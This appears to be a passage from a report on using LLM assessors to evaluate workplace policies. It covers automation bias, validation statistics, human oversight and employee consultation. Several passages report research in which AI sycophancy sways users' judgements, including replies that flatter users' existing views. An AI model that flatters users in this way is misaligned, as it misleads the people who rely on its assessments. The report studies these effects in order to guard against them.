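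This is encouraging for leaders, who know their firms and have to live with the results of their policies. The executives in the Nvidia experiment were also experienced, but presumably few of them forecast share prices for a living. Still, the review compares a few studies that differed in many ways, so it can only suggest that expertise and realistic tasks explain the difference.

Some features of policy work would make automation bias more likely. Most of the studies that found it asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, as leaders must when they forecast employees' reactions. People also rely on AI more when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and leaders are most likely to seek advice about policies like that. People who get tired while searching through text may read only the passages the AI has highlighted. An AI assessor that flagged three clauses of a long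 attendance policy could draw attention away from a fourth.

Ziadeh and Knoche also describe customisation bias, in which people trust a system too much because they have adjusted it and mistakenly think its output reflects their own knowledge. A leader who has spent an hour refining a prompt may trust the resulting assessment for the same reason.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject AI advice that would have helped them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants could revise their answers when an AI disagreed, and they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The experimental treatment made them follow its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and the share of correct answers fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%.

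For every 100 recommendations that people turned down, they gave about 60 fewer correct answers than if they had accepted the advice (2.7 / 4.5 = 0.6). The AI would have been right in about 85 of those 100 cases, while the participants were right in only about 25. Leaders may also worry that withdrawing a policy because a chatbot criticised it could make them look weak.

People are more averse to AI advice on moral questions, though less so when they see the advice. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed 642 people dilemmas from *The Ethicist*. When participants saw only the dilemma, they preferred to consult an AI in 27.4% of cases. When they could read advice from both GPT-4 and the columnist, Appiah, with the sources named, they chose GPT-4's as more useful in 46.8% of cases. This rose to 53.7% when the sources were hidden.

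The first increase is partly due to a change in the question, from whom people would like to consult to which advice was more useful. The difference between 46.8% and 53.7% is a more direct measure of aversion, since only the label changed. In four of the 20 dilemmas, reading the advice made people less likely to choose GPT-4. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move unattended belongings on a beach, and Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. A leader with a practical question about exceptions to the attendance rule might also be disappointed by abstract advice.

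Leaders with algorithm aversion may still be susceptible to sycophancy, because they may accept advice that matches their views and reject the rest. Suppose a leader is right about 14 of 20 policies and an assessor is right about 16. If she follows the assessor only when it agrees with her, she still gets 14 right, but she becomes more confident about every policy they agree on, including any they both misjudged.

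### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy for overreliance is to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on a recommendation when they see it first. They add that people who form a hypothesis and then check it with AI can use the advice better and decide more accurately, but they give no effect sizes.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered on their own and then saw an AI's suggestion, after which their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. This comparison of the same people before and after shows that the advice was useful, but not that answering first made them use it better.

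The AI's agreement also seems to have discouraged people from reading carefully. The researchers hid an attention test in one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. In every one of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer, which was correct. The researchers concede that they hid the test too well, and the task was the easiest in the set. But a leader who has already decided that the attendance rule is fair might stop reading at "this policy is broadly fair" and miss a later warning about carers.

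Recording an opinion before consulting AI may not protect a leader much from its influence. In the Nvidia experiment, all the executives recorded a private forecast before they consulted ChatGPT, and consulting it still made them more optimistic and less accurate. A written first opinion does let a leader see afterwards what the AI changed, but it takes some time, and a leader who has publicly committed to a judgement may find it harder to abandon.

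Another approach is to show an explanation without the AI's verdict. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested this with 221 people and repeated the experiment with 270. Compared with minimal feedback, explanations without a recommendation had a greater immediate benefit (r = 0.31) and led to more learning (r = 0.23). Both effects are small to moderate, where 0 means no difference. Giving the explanation only as feedback produced about as much learning (r = 0.22) but no immediate benefit. Users must reach the conclusion themselves, which may frustrate a leader who wanted a quick answer. For the attendance rule, the assessor could explain how commuting time and managers' discretion affect fairness without giving a score.

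An AI system can also present evidence for and against each option. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not markedly change how people thought. Only 62.6% of participants looked at both sides in every round, although the researchers paid substantial bonuses for good performance.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from sycophancy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants believed a reply came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its sycophantic replies influenced them just as much. Making the replies less warm did not reduce their influence either, so instructing an AI to "be professional" may only make its flattery sound more neutral.

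Only discussion with colleagues improved the executives' forecasts, and the experiment tested forecasts for just one share over one month. Discussion also takes up several people's time. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining it with AI advice, but nobody in their experiment did both. A group might notice ChatGPT's excessive optimism, or might be swayed by its confident answer.

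## How to validate an AI assessor before relying on it

A firm can test an AI assessor by showing it the firm's old policies, whose effects are already known, and counting how often it judges those effects correctly. Most of the effort goes into making the test fair.

### Choosing one question and one use

The firm should first write down what it will ask the assessor and what it will do with the answer. Later events must be able to show that the answer was wrong, so "Is the attendance rule any good?" is too vague. The firm could instead ask "Will this rule cause serious distress within three months, and in which groups?", once it has defined serious distress. For example, it might count a group of at least 20 employees as seriously distressed if one in ten moves up two or more points on a seven-point distress scale. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the firm has to choose them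 before it sees any results.

The intended use determines which errors matter. If a warning leads only to an hour's conversation with the staff council, false alarms do little harm, and the firm should want an assessor that misses very few real problems. False alarms do much more harm if a warning would stop the policy.

An assessor's success in one use is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Hullman and colleagues describe models that do well on one test of a concept but badly on another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, an assessor that can explain why people resent broken promises may still fail to notice that a policy breaks one.

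### Collecting past policies and reactions

For a forecast, the reference judgement is what employees reported feeling. The firm needs to measure this both before and after the announcement, because staff who score 5 out of 7 for distress under a new rule may have scored 5 under the old one. It also helps to compare them with a group the policy didn't affect. If distress rose by 0.8 points among staff on a new rota and by 0.3 in a branch that kept the old one, the new rota probably accounts for about 0.5 points of the rise.

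The unhappiest employees may have left before the second survey, so the firm should count resignations and sick leave too. Other employees may have reacted to a rumour. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that people judge an algorithm's fairness against their own idea of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. People probably judge policies the same way, so the survey should ask what they think the rule requires.

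The collection should include every policy from a fixed period. If staff assemble it from memory, they will mostly remember the disasters, and the assessor's warnings will be right more often than they would be in ordinary use.

The assessor should see only the information a leader had when deciding on the policy. For example, a later version of an attendance rule with a new paragraph on exceptions for carers would reveal who had complained.

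### Keeping out cases the model may know

As in a test of simulated employees, the cases must not appear in the model's training data. Developers of the largest models usually publish the cutoff date of their training data but not the data. Hullman and colleagues therefore advise researchers who use such models to study only situations that arose after that date. The firm should also switch off web search. Removing the firm's name from the documents may not be enough if other details identify it.

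Researchers rarely check LLMs' predictions against people's responses on new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared LLMs with human participants, only one of which did this.

The newest models have the latest cut-off dates, so this rule could leave a firm with only three or four usable policies. Unpublished internal policies are the next best material. Hullman and colleagues describe another option, which is to define a complete set of cases, draw the test cases from it at random, and keep them apart from the cases used to develop the prompt. The accuracy estimate is then sound for that set even if the model has memorised some of it, but it is sound only for that set, and the leader wants to know how accurate the model will be on next year's policies.

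In the cleanest test, the firm has the assessor forecast the effects of each new policy, seals the forecast, and opens it once the reactions are in. The model can't have read about the outcome, and leaders can't spoil the test by amending the policy in response to a warning. But a firm that introduces four policies a year would wait a very long time for enough results to judge the assessor, and some people will reasonably object to sealing a warning that may be right.

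### Fixing the settings and the pass mark

Before the test, the firm should fix the model version, full prompt, randomness setting and number of runs. Any experiments with these should use a separate batch of old policies, because equally defensible settings gave opposite results in simulations of people's survey answers.

The pass mark must also be set before the test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no established standard exists for deciding whether a score of, say, 0.6 is good enough for an LLM to replace people. A sensible pass mark is based on how well the people who would otherwise do the job perform. Managers and human resources staff should make forecasts from the same documents as the assessor, without seeing its forecasts. They should work at another site or have joined the firm recently, because people who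 lived through a policy remember how it went.

The assessor should also do better than a simple rule, such as "expect serious distress whenever a policy takes pay, time or flexibility away from a tenth of the staff". If it doesn't, the firm can use the rule instead, free of charge.

The next step is to run framing tests, which check whether the assessor's verdicts change when the same policy is described differently. If more verdicts change than the firm decided in advance to allow, there is little point in scoring the past policies.

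### Scoring sixty past policies

Suppose a firm has 60 past policies that it did not use to develop the prompt, and 12 of them caused serious distress. The assessor flags 15 of the 60 as harmful, 8 of them correctly.

| | Caused serious distress | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 41 | 45 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of all the assessor's answers that were right, which is (8 + 41) ÷ 60 = 81.7%. A colleague who called every policy harmless without reading any of them would get only one fewer right, scoring 48 ÷ 60 = 80%. When most policies are harmless, an assessor that finds some of the harmful ones can have nearly the same accuracy as a person who finds none.

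The assessor's recall, the share of harmful policies it found, is 67% (8 ÷ 12). Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 53% (8 ÷ 15). For a leader, a warning from this assessor therefore means a roughly even chance of serious distress, compared with 20% for a policy picked at random. Unflagged policies are less risky, but 4 of the 45 (9%) still caused serious distress.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The assessor flagged 25% of the policies, and 20% were harmful. If it had placed its flags at random, it would have flagged a harmful policy 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time and passed a harmless one 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time. It would therefore have been right 65% of the time by luck. Then

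kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.817 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.48.

The assessor achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. A perfect assessor would score 1, and the colleague who called everything harmless would score 0.

Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real evaluations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that an LLM judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, so a firm should always report it with the table of hits and misses.

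### Why twelve harmful policies are too few

The figure of 67% depends on only 12 policies. One more success would have made it 75%, and one fewer 58%. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain such a percentage is. If the assessor finds a share p of n harmful policies, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the firm could repeat the test many times with new policies, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the assessor's true rate. For 8 out of 12, the interval runs from 39% to 86%. The assessor may miss most harmful policies or catch nearly all of them, and this test can't tell the firm which.

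With three times as many policies and the same success rate (24 out of 36), the interval would run from 50% to 80%. With 67 out of 100, it would run from 57% to 75%. But if one policy in five is harmful, the firm would need about 500 past policies to find 100 harmful ones. The formula also assumes the policies are independent, but policies from one firm often share an author and an audience, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

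Suppose the firm also tests the simple rule on the same 60 policies, and the rule flags 14, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 57% and its kappa is 0.51, both slightly better than the assessor's. The rule raised only one fewer false alarm, which doesn't show that it is better, but the firm also has no evidence that the LLM adds anything. It should then check whether the rule and the assessor missed the same four policies. If the rule caught three of the assessor's misses, flagging every policy that either one flags would find 11 of the 12, but would also raise more false alarms.

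The samples get even smaller when the firm reports results by employee group. In that breakdown, a flag should count as correct only if the assessor named the right group. If three of the 12 harmful policies mainly hurt carers and the assessor found two, the interval for carers runs from 21% to 94%. The firm should still publish the breakdown, because an overall score can hide a failure in one group. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found such a failure in ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. Four LLMs could stand in for a typical rater from the whole pool, but only one could do so in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

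### Testing calibration

A flag doesn't show how likely the assessor thinks harm is, so the firm can also ask for a probability. An assessor is well calibrated if about 70% of the policies to which it gives a 70% chance of serious distress go on to cause it, and likewise for other probabilities. (This is different from the statistical calibration that corrects a simulated average with real answers.) The firm tests this by grouping policies by their stated probability. Suppose the 60 policies came out like this, with a flag for anything above 50%:

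| Stated chance of serious distress | Policies | Harmful policies expected | Harmful policies observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 2 (7%) |
| 30% | 15 | 4.5 | 2 (13%) |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 5 (50%) |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 (60%) |
| All | 60 | 19 | 12 (20%) |

Only 5 of the 10 policies rated 70% likely to be harmful were harmful. That alone is weak evidence of a problem, because the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%, which includes 70%. The totals are better evidence, because the stated probabilities imply 19 harmful policies and there were 12. If the probabilities were right and the policies independent, a total that low would occur only about 1% of the time, so this assessor almost certainly exaggerates the risk.

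A leader could correct for this by reading "70%" as "50%", but the firm should first test the correction on new policies.

Good calibration isn't enough, either. An assessor that gave every policy a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated on these 60 policies and completely useless. The Brier score detects this, because it also rewards telling harmful policies from harmless ones. It is the average of

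(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the policy caused serious distress and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The assessor in the table scores 0.143, and the one that always answers 20% scores 0.160. The stated probabilities therefore carry some information, but not much.

### Fairness verdicts when people disagree

The best available reference for fairness is a set of reasoned judgements from several experts and from employees who live under the policy. Measured feelings can't serve as the reference because employees can resent a just rule. Panel members should write their reasons before seeing anyone else's, and give separate ratings for the outcome, the procedure and how the firm treated people. Employees know how the rule works in practice, and experts may notice affected groups that nobody on the panel belongs to.

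The firm should first check how well its human raters agree. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and LLMs labelled the same 90 cases in an astronomy pilot. Kappa between human raters was only 0.17, so there was hardly any shared judgement for a model to match. Agreement between the models was about 0.6, so validating one LLM against another, a common and inexpensive check, would have made the labels seem reliable. The study recommends measuring human agreement before scoring any judge.

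Agreement between humans also shows how high a score the assessor could reasonably reach. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. On what happened to the model's original claim, an LLM judge and a human expert had a modest kappa of 0.52, but two humans reached only 0.54. Part of the disagreement came from the categories. Where both humans agreed, the judge chose their label only 44.9% of the time with four labels, but 85.2% of the time after the researchers merged these into two, for keeping or dropping the claim. A firm will likewise get more usable ratings by asking "Can a refused employee appeal to someone other than the manager who refused?" than by asking for a fairness score out of ten.

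People will still disagree about some cases even when the questions are clear. The firm should keep that disagreement in the data, because a majority label hides the people who object. Testing the assessor only on cases where people agree would also make it look better than it is. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. An LLM judge's yes-no ratings matched theirs 93% of the time on those items, and its performance fell as the raters disagreed more.

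*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, and then comparing the whole distribution of their ratings with the model's. In the paper's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped identify the best AI judge more than any other change tested.

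Guerdan and colleagues also compared five LLMs, all now old, as judges of toxic online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the usual check against the majority label, but it made the same decision as the raters on only 55% of comments. Mistral Small, the best judge, did so on 84%. This result assumes that 30% of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" if they could have chosen more than one answer. If none of them would have, Claude was much the better judge. Nobody asked the raters, so the data can't show whether the assumption is right. A firm therefore has good reason to ask its own raters whether they would accept more than one answer.

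### Testing whether an assessor can replace a rater

Omar and colleagues offer a direct test of whether an LLM can stand in for one human rater. It takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one at random with the LLM's, and compares the agreement within the two panels. The calculation is repeated on many random resamples of the items to allow for chance. The LLM passes if, with 95% confidence,

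agreement with the LLM > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

Agreement is 1 when perfect and 0 when no better than chance. If the human raters of a firm's policies agree at 0.40, agreement on the panel that includes the assessor has to stay above 0.34. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

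The older test by Calderon and colleagues needs only 50 to 100 items, but the same people must rate all of them. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the LLM or that person agrees more closely with the rest. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, after an allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, as they are for a policy that affects people's pay or health.

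Omar and colleagues ran their test on 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, using 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. On ethical judgements of real-life anecdotes, humans agreed at 0.38. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.45, while including Qwen3 14B lowered it to 0.10. On the Loneliness dataset, humans agreed at 0.90, but no panel that included an LLM got above 0.61. An assessor that does well on moral anecdotes may therefore do badly on emotional material, so the firm has to test it on both.

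A pass means that the assessor resembles a typical rater, not that it is right, because the test can't detect mistakes that the assessor shares with people. If every rater overlooks the contract cleaners, who can't work from home, an assessor that overlooks them too will pass. An assessor can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of raters. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend testing each group separately when the ratings are meant to represent different perspectives.

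### Indicators that employees help to define

Raters also need something specific to judge. In workshops at Kiva, Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked employees what would indicate the highest level of fairness, a middling level and a failure. Participants in every workshop chose three indicators, but they struggled to combine them into one overall assessment, partly because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

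The resulting list of indicators covers all three parts of organisational justice. It includes the depth and quality of the information people receive, how they perceive the software that makes recommendations, and how risks and benefits fall on different groups. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want the indicators to be read together and to start discussions.

For the attendance rule, employees might choose to measure the share of refusals that come with a written reason, how often two managers decide similar cases differently, and the extra hours of travel per week in each group. Such indicators make an assessor easier to test. After three months, a firm can check the prediction that "managers in sales will refuse twice as many requests as managers in finance", whereas "the rule may be applied inconsistently" is almost impossible to refute.

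Kiva's employees spoke for its borrowers and lenders, who took no part in the workshops. A firm that asked only its managers to choose indicators would have a worse version of this problem, because managers decide on the exceptions. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that open invitations can also over-represent the people who are most vocal or have the most time, and a carer with a two-hour commute is unlikely to be among them.

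### Repeating the test after a model change

A validation result applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. Developers release new models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, and the biases of newer models can be different as well as smaller. The firm should keep using the same version where the supplier allows it, and repeat the whole test whenever the model, its prompt or the documents it can search change.

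When an AI assessor is updated, the organisation should compare the old and new versions' judgements policy by policy. If the old version found 8 of 12 harmful policies, the new one might also find 8, but not the same 8. A manager who had learned to trust the assessor to spot problems with shift patterns could then be wrong to do so, even though the totals match.

The test policies become a less reliable test if staff keep adjusting the prompt to suit them, so the firm should add new policies every year and hold back some that nobody has used. Its contract should also prohibit the supplier from training models on what the firm submits.

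### A shared benchmark of policies

Since few firms have 500 past policies with good measurements, a convincing test probably requires many firms to pool theirs. An entry in the shared benchmark might contain:

- the policy and announcement as employees received them, with the date and the facts that leaders had at the time
- distress and perceived fairness in each group before the announcement and a week, three months and a year after it, along with resignations, absences and results from a comparison group
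- every expert's and employee's fairness ratings, with their reasons and no majority label
- reworded versions with the same facts, and versions that change one important fact
- forecasts by managers, by human resources staff and by a simple rule.

Altered versions of a policy would test two things. An assessor's verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes, but become more favourable when the policy gains a real right of appeal. An assessor that gave every version 6 out of 10 would pass the first test and fail the second.

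A benchmark with ten policies from each of 50 firms would be more informative than one with 100 from each of five, because policies within a firm resemble one another. The test policies should come from firms whose policies the developers have never seen. Contributors would have to submit every policy from a fixed period, or they would leave out the embarrassing ones. Even so, firms that volunteer probably treat their staff better than average, so the benchmark might contain too few serious failures.

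Privacy limits how much detail the benchmark could include. In a group of four carers, colleagues could easily work out who reported severe distress, so the organisers would have to merge small groups, whose reactions are often the ones a leader most needs to predict. An independent body could hold the data and run the models itself, which would protect employees and keep the test policies out of future models' training data.

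The benchmark should report recall, precision, calibration and group results separately, because a single ranking would encourage firms to buy the top-ranked model without testing it themselves. The results of Omar and colleagues suggest this would be a mistake, since the same model can pass on one task and fail on another.

### Matching the evidence to the use

Some uses don't need the full procedure. An assessor used to list concerns mainly has to avoid missing serious ones. Using it to draft survey questions requires even less validation, because employees will supply the answers.

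Some researchers propose using LLMs only to compare options, reasoning that they exaggerate the size of effects but may still get the order right. Hullman and colleagues warn that these rankings are less fine-grained than they appear. In one set of simulated experiments they describe, an LLM correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both errors concerned smaller effects. Two drafts of an attendance rule often differ only slightly, so an assessor may be least dependable on the choices that leaders find hardest.

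A firm can test an assessor's rankings on pairs of policies, or on two versions of one policy used in different branches. An assessor that was guessing would pick the better one about half the time. If it is right about 14 pairs out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 48% to 85%, which includes 50%, so it could still be guessing. If it is right about 35 out of 50, the interval runs from 56% to 81%, which excludes 50%.

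A verdict needs the most evidence, because a leader may act on it without looking further. The numbers of cases in the table are rough minimums. The figure of 20 policies in the first row is a judgement, and the other figures follow from the intervals above and the work of Omar and colleagues.

| Use | Reference judgement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing concerns | Concerns that experts and affected employees raised, and problems that appeared later | On about 20 unseen policies, the assessor finds serious concerns that the firm's own staff missed, and the list stays short enough to read |
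| Drafting survey questions | Answers and comments from a small pilot with real employees | Employees understand the questions, find none of them leading, and say that nothing important is missing |
| Ranking options | Measured reactions to pairs of policies or versions | On at least 50 unseen pairs, the assessor beats guessing, managers and a simple rule, and its order survives rewording and holds within each group |
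| Giving a verdict on distress | Reactions measured before and after, by group | About 100 harmful policies among the test cases, acceptable recall and precision in each group, good calibration, and better results than managers and a simple rule |
| Giving a verdict on fairness | Reasoned judgements from several experts and affected employees, with disagreement kept | A stated moral standard, human agreement of at least 0.2, about 100 policies with three or more ratings each, and a pass in every employee group |

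## Human oversight, employee participation and the law

Few firms have enough past policies to validate an AI assessor's verdicts. Many will instead rely on a person to check each verdict before anyone acts on it. This check makes the assessor safe only under conditions that policy-making often doesn't meet.

### What a reviewer needs

A useful reviewer has information that the AI lacks, enough time to use it, authority to overrule the AI's answer, and no stake in approving that answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions. It adds that reviewers should train on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overruling the AI should not harm their careers.

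Suppose the operations director who wrote the four-day attendance rule also reviews the AI assessor's verdict on it. She has promised the board that the office will be full by spring. She doesn't know every employee who looks after a sick parent, because some have never told her. The assessment arrives on Friday, and the announcement goes out on Monday. She knows why she wants the rule, she can overrule the assessor, and nobody in the process can reverse her decision.

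She will probably catch more of the assessor's false alarms than its missed problems. A false alarm gives her a reason to look for the flaw in the assessment, but when the assessor misses a real problem, she gets the result she hoped for and will probably read no further.

In the example of the 60 past policies, the assessor flagged 8 of the 12 harmful ones. If the people who wrote the policies caught one of the four it missed but persuaded themselves to ignore two of its eight correct warnings, the firm would stop 8 + 1 − 2 = 7 harmful policies, one fewer than if it had followed the assessor.

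Giving the review to somebody else removes the personal stake, but the new reviewer may be reluctant to challenge a superior. For example, a personnel officer two grades below the director may see that the rule has no appeal procedure and put off mentioning it.

Time should be easier to find, since a firm that writes four major policies a year can spend a few days reviewing each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many, which applies better to the decisions made under a policy. If 300 employees ask for exceptions and an AI system drafts the replies, managers may soon approve them unread.

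### Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

The evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, although they were experts doing a task close to their normal work. The physicians missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

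Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who never responded to a claim. The reviewers had to check whether each case met a series of requirements. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they matched its accuracy on most requirements and sometimes exceeded it. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most.

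Checking a court file is probably easier than checking a fairness verdict, because the reviewer has a list of requirements to check. A leader reading "this policy is broadly fair" has no such list unless the firm writes one. Including questions such as "Can an employee whose request is refused appeal to someone else?" would make the leader's task more like the court reviewers' than the physicians'.

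Reviewers' habits can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then gradually returned towards their old practice. A firm that checks its reviewers only in the first month could misjudge how they will use the assessor in the second year.

None of these studies is about workplace policy, and few studies in the field examine oversight in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

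A second LLM used in place of a human reviewer may be weakest at noticing what a document leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, LLMs checking AI-written clinical notes were much worse at detecting omissions than at detecting false statements. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking more votes, failed to make them usable for detecting omissions. The most serious faults in the attendance rule are omissions, such as the lack of an appeal procedure.

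*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the firm sends them only the 15 flagged policies out of 60, even excellent reviewers will miss the 4 harmful ones among the other 45. Reading a random 10 of those 45 would turn up about one of the four on average. That is a small result for the effort, but finding even one would show the firm that the assessor misses harmful policies.

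### Why a forecast cannot replace consultation

Even if an assessor could predict exactly what each of the 1,000 employees would say about the attendance rule, the firm would still have a reason to ask them. One of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure is that it takes account of the opinions of the groups it affects, and people commonly understand this as a right to be heard. Similarly, a judge who could predict a defendant's testimony word for word would still have to let him give it.

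In a consultation, employees can also question the reason for the rule, offer a trade, or change their minds after hearing from a colleague, none of which a forecast can do for them. A carer who would have rated the draft 2 out of 7 might propose a version with fixed office days that she would rate 5.

Lester Coch and John French's *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948) describes the best-known early experiment on participation, which took place in a pyjama factory in Virginia. Management needed to change how several groups of pieceworkers did their jobs. It simply explained the change to 18 pressers. A group of 13 folders sent representatives to help plan their change, and all 15 examiners in two other groups helped plan theirs. Within 40 days, 17% of the pressers had quit, and nobody had left the other groups. The examiners' output rose about 14% above its old level, while the pressers'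 output did not recover during the study.

The groups were very small and did different jobs, and 17% of an 18-person group is about three people. When French and two colleagues tried something similar in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no difference to output. The original result is therefore weak evidence that consultation raises productivity.

There is better evidence that being heard makes a decision seem fairer. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students draw up timetables to meet a target. The experimenter asked some students for their views before setting the target, asked others only after announcing it, and did not ask the rest. Students asked beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those asked too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who were not asked at all.

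This result supports consultation but also shows how a firm could abuse it. If people feel better after a hearing that can't affect the outcome, a leader can make a decision seem fair by holding an empty hearing, which is what Fortin and Fellenz object to. The tactic may not work for long, because people who come to suspect a consultation is a sham can react worse than if nobody had asked them. Researchers on voice call this the frustration effect.

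### Screening drafts before anyone sees them

A defender of AI assessors can accept all of this and still argue that they are useful before staff are consulted. If the director has five drafts and two would obviously disrupt carers' weeks badly, showing those two to staff would frighten people needlessly. Employees also have limited patience for consultation, and they may use it up on an objection that an LLM could have found in a minute. Leaders already show drafts to lawyers privately, and few employees would call that unfair.

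This seems right but incomplete. It uses the assessor to list concerns, which LLMs do fairly well, and a false alarm leads only to some redrafting. But private screening also determines which options employees get to discuss. In the tests by Guey and colleagues, the answers of all ten models leaned towards remote work, so a leader might drop an office-based draft after reading the assessor's concerns, even if many staff would have liked it. Those staff might include people who live alone or have nowhere quiet to work at home, and they would never learn that the draft existed.

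Screening can also make the later consultation less open. A director who has revised a draft six times in response to an LLM's feedback may feel she has already dealt with the objections. She can reduce both risks by consulting staff on the problem the firm wants to fix as well as on the draft. She would tell them which options she rejected and why, and which parts of the rule can still change.

### A review of the attendance rule

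At the start of the review, before anyone uses the AI assessor, the director and at least one person who did not write the rule should each record what they expect the rule to do, to whom, and how sure they are. The firm can then see afterwards what the AI changed.

Someone other than the director then runs the assessor, with a fixed prompt that doesn't reveal who wrote the rule or what answer she hopes for. One named person, ideally the director's superior, makes the final decision. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an AI assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action, which is easy to forget. The firm could decide, for example, to reconsider the rule within a month if distress rises by a point in any group of at least 20 people.

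Employee representatives should see the assessment itself, along with the prompt and the model's name. A summary isn't enough, because a small change in the question can reverse the answer, and the representatives may want to put the question their own way. They can also correct the facts. Everybody's views then go into a record of disagreements, which might look like this:

| Issue | Director's first view | Assessor | Employee representatives | Decision |
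|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long commutes | Minor | Serious | Serious | Pay the extra fares for six months |
| No appeal | Managers know their teams | Not mentioned | Serious | Appeal to a manager in another department |
| Anger among staff | None | Widespread | Mostly among carers | Measure it in the pilot |

If the firm kept only the decisions, nobody could later discover that the assessor had missed the lack of an appeal or overestimated the anger. By keeping the full record, the firm gradually collects the cases it needs to validate the assessor, and it can also check the forecasts made by the director and the representatives.

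The next step is a pilot, in which the firm could choose a quarter of its teams at random to follow the rule for three months, and survey everyone before and after. A quarter of the 1,000 employees would include only about 25 of the 100 carers, so the firm might add some teams with many carers and analyse them separately. People in the pilot need a quick way out if the rule does them serious harm.

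The firm should repeat the survey after a year, since some reactions fade and others build up. Employees also need a way to challenge the policy itself, separate from appeals against individual refusals. If 60 carers appeal one at a time, a manager can reject each case as an exception, and nobody has to consider whether the rule is wrong.

The full procedure takes months, which is too long for minor workplace rules. Researchers have tested some parts of it, but nobody appears to have tested them all together. BT's job-allocation system, which its technicians helped design, is an encouraging example of participation, but there was no comparison group.

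### Safeguards for simulated employees

A firm that builds simulated employees from real people's records needs further safeguards. Vaid and Whillans, who propose such simulations, argue that testing a policy on a replica of a real person lies between modelling and experimenting on that person. They advise treating it as closer to an experiment.

Employees would therefore have to consent when they join, when the firm wants to ask a substantially new question, and from time to time because people change. For example, an employee who agreed to help plan the introduction of an AI tool has not agreed to let the firm predict how she would react to a pay cut.

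Vaid and Whillans also want to keep the simulation's output out of personnel records. The software should make it technically impossible to use a forecast in a performance review or disciplinary case, since a written promise is easier to break. Firms should log every query, use contracts to ban the merging of data, and allow outside audits. Without logs, a manager could ask which members of her team would resign quietly.

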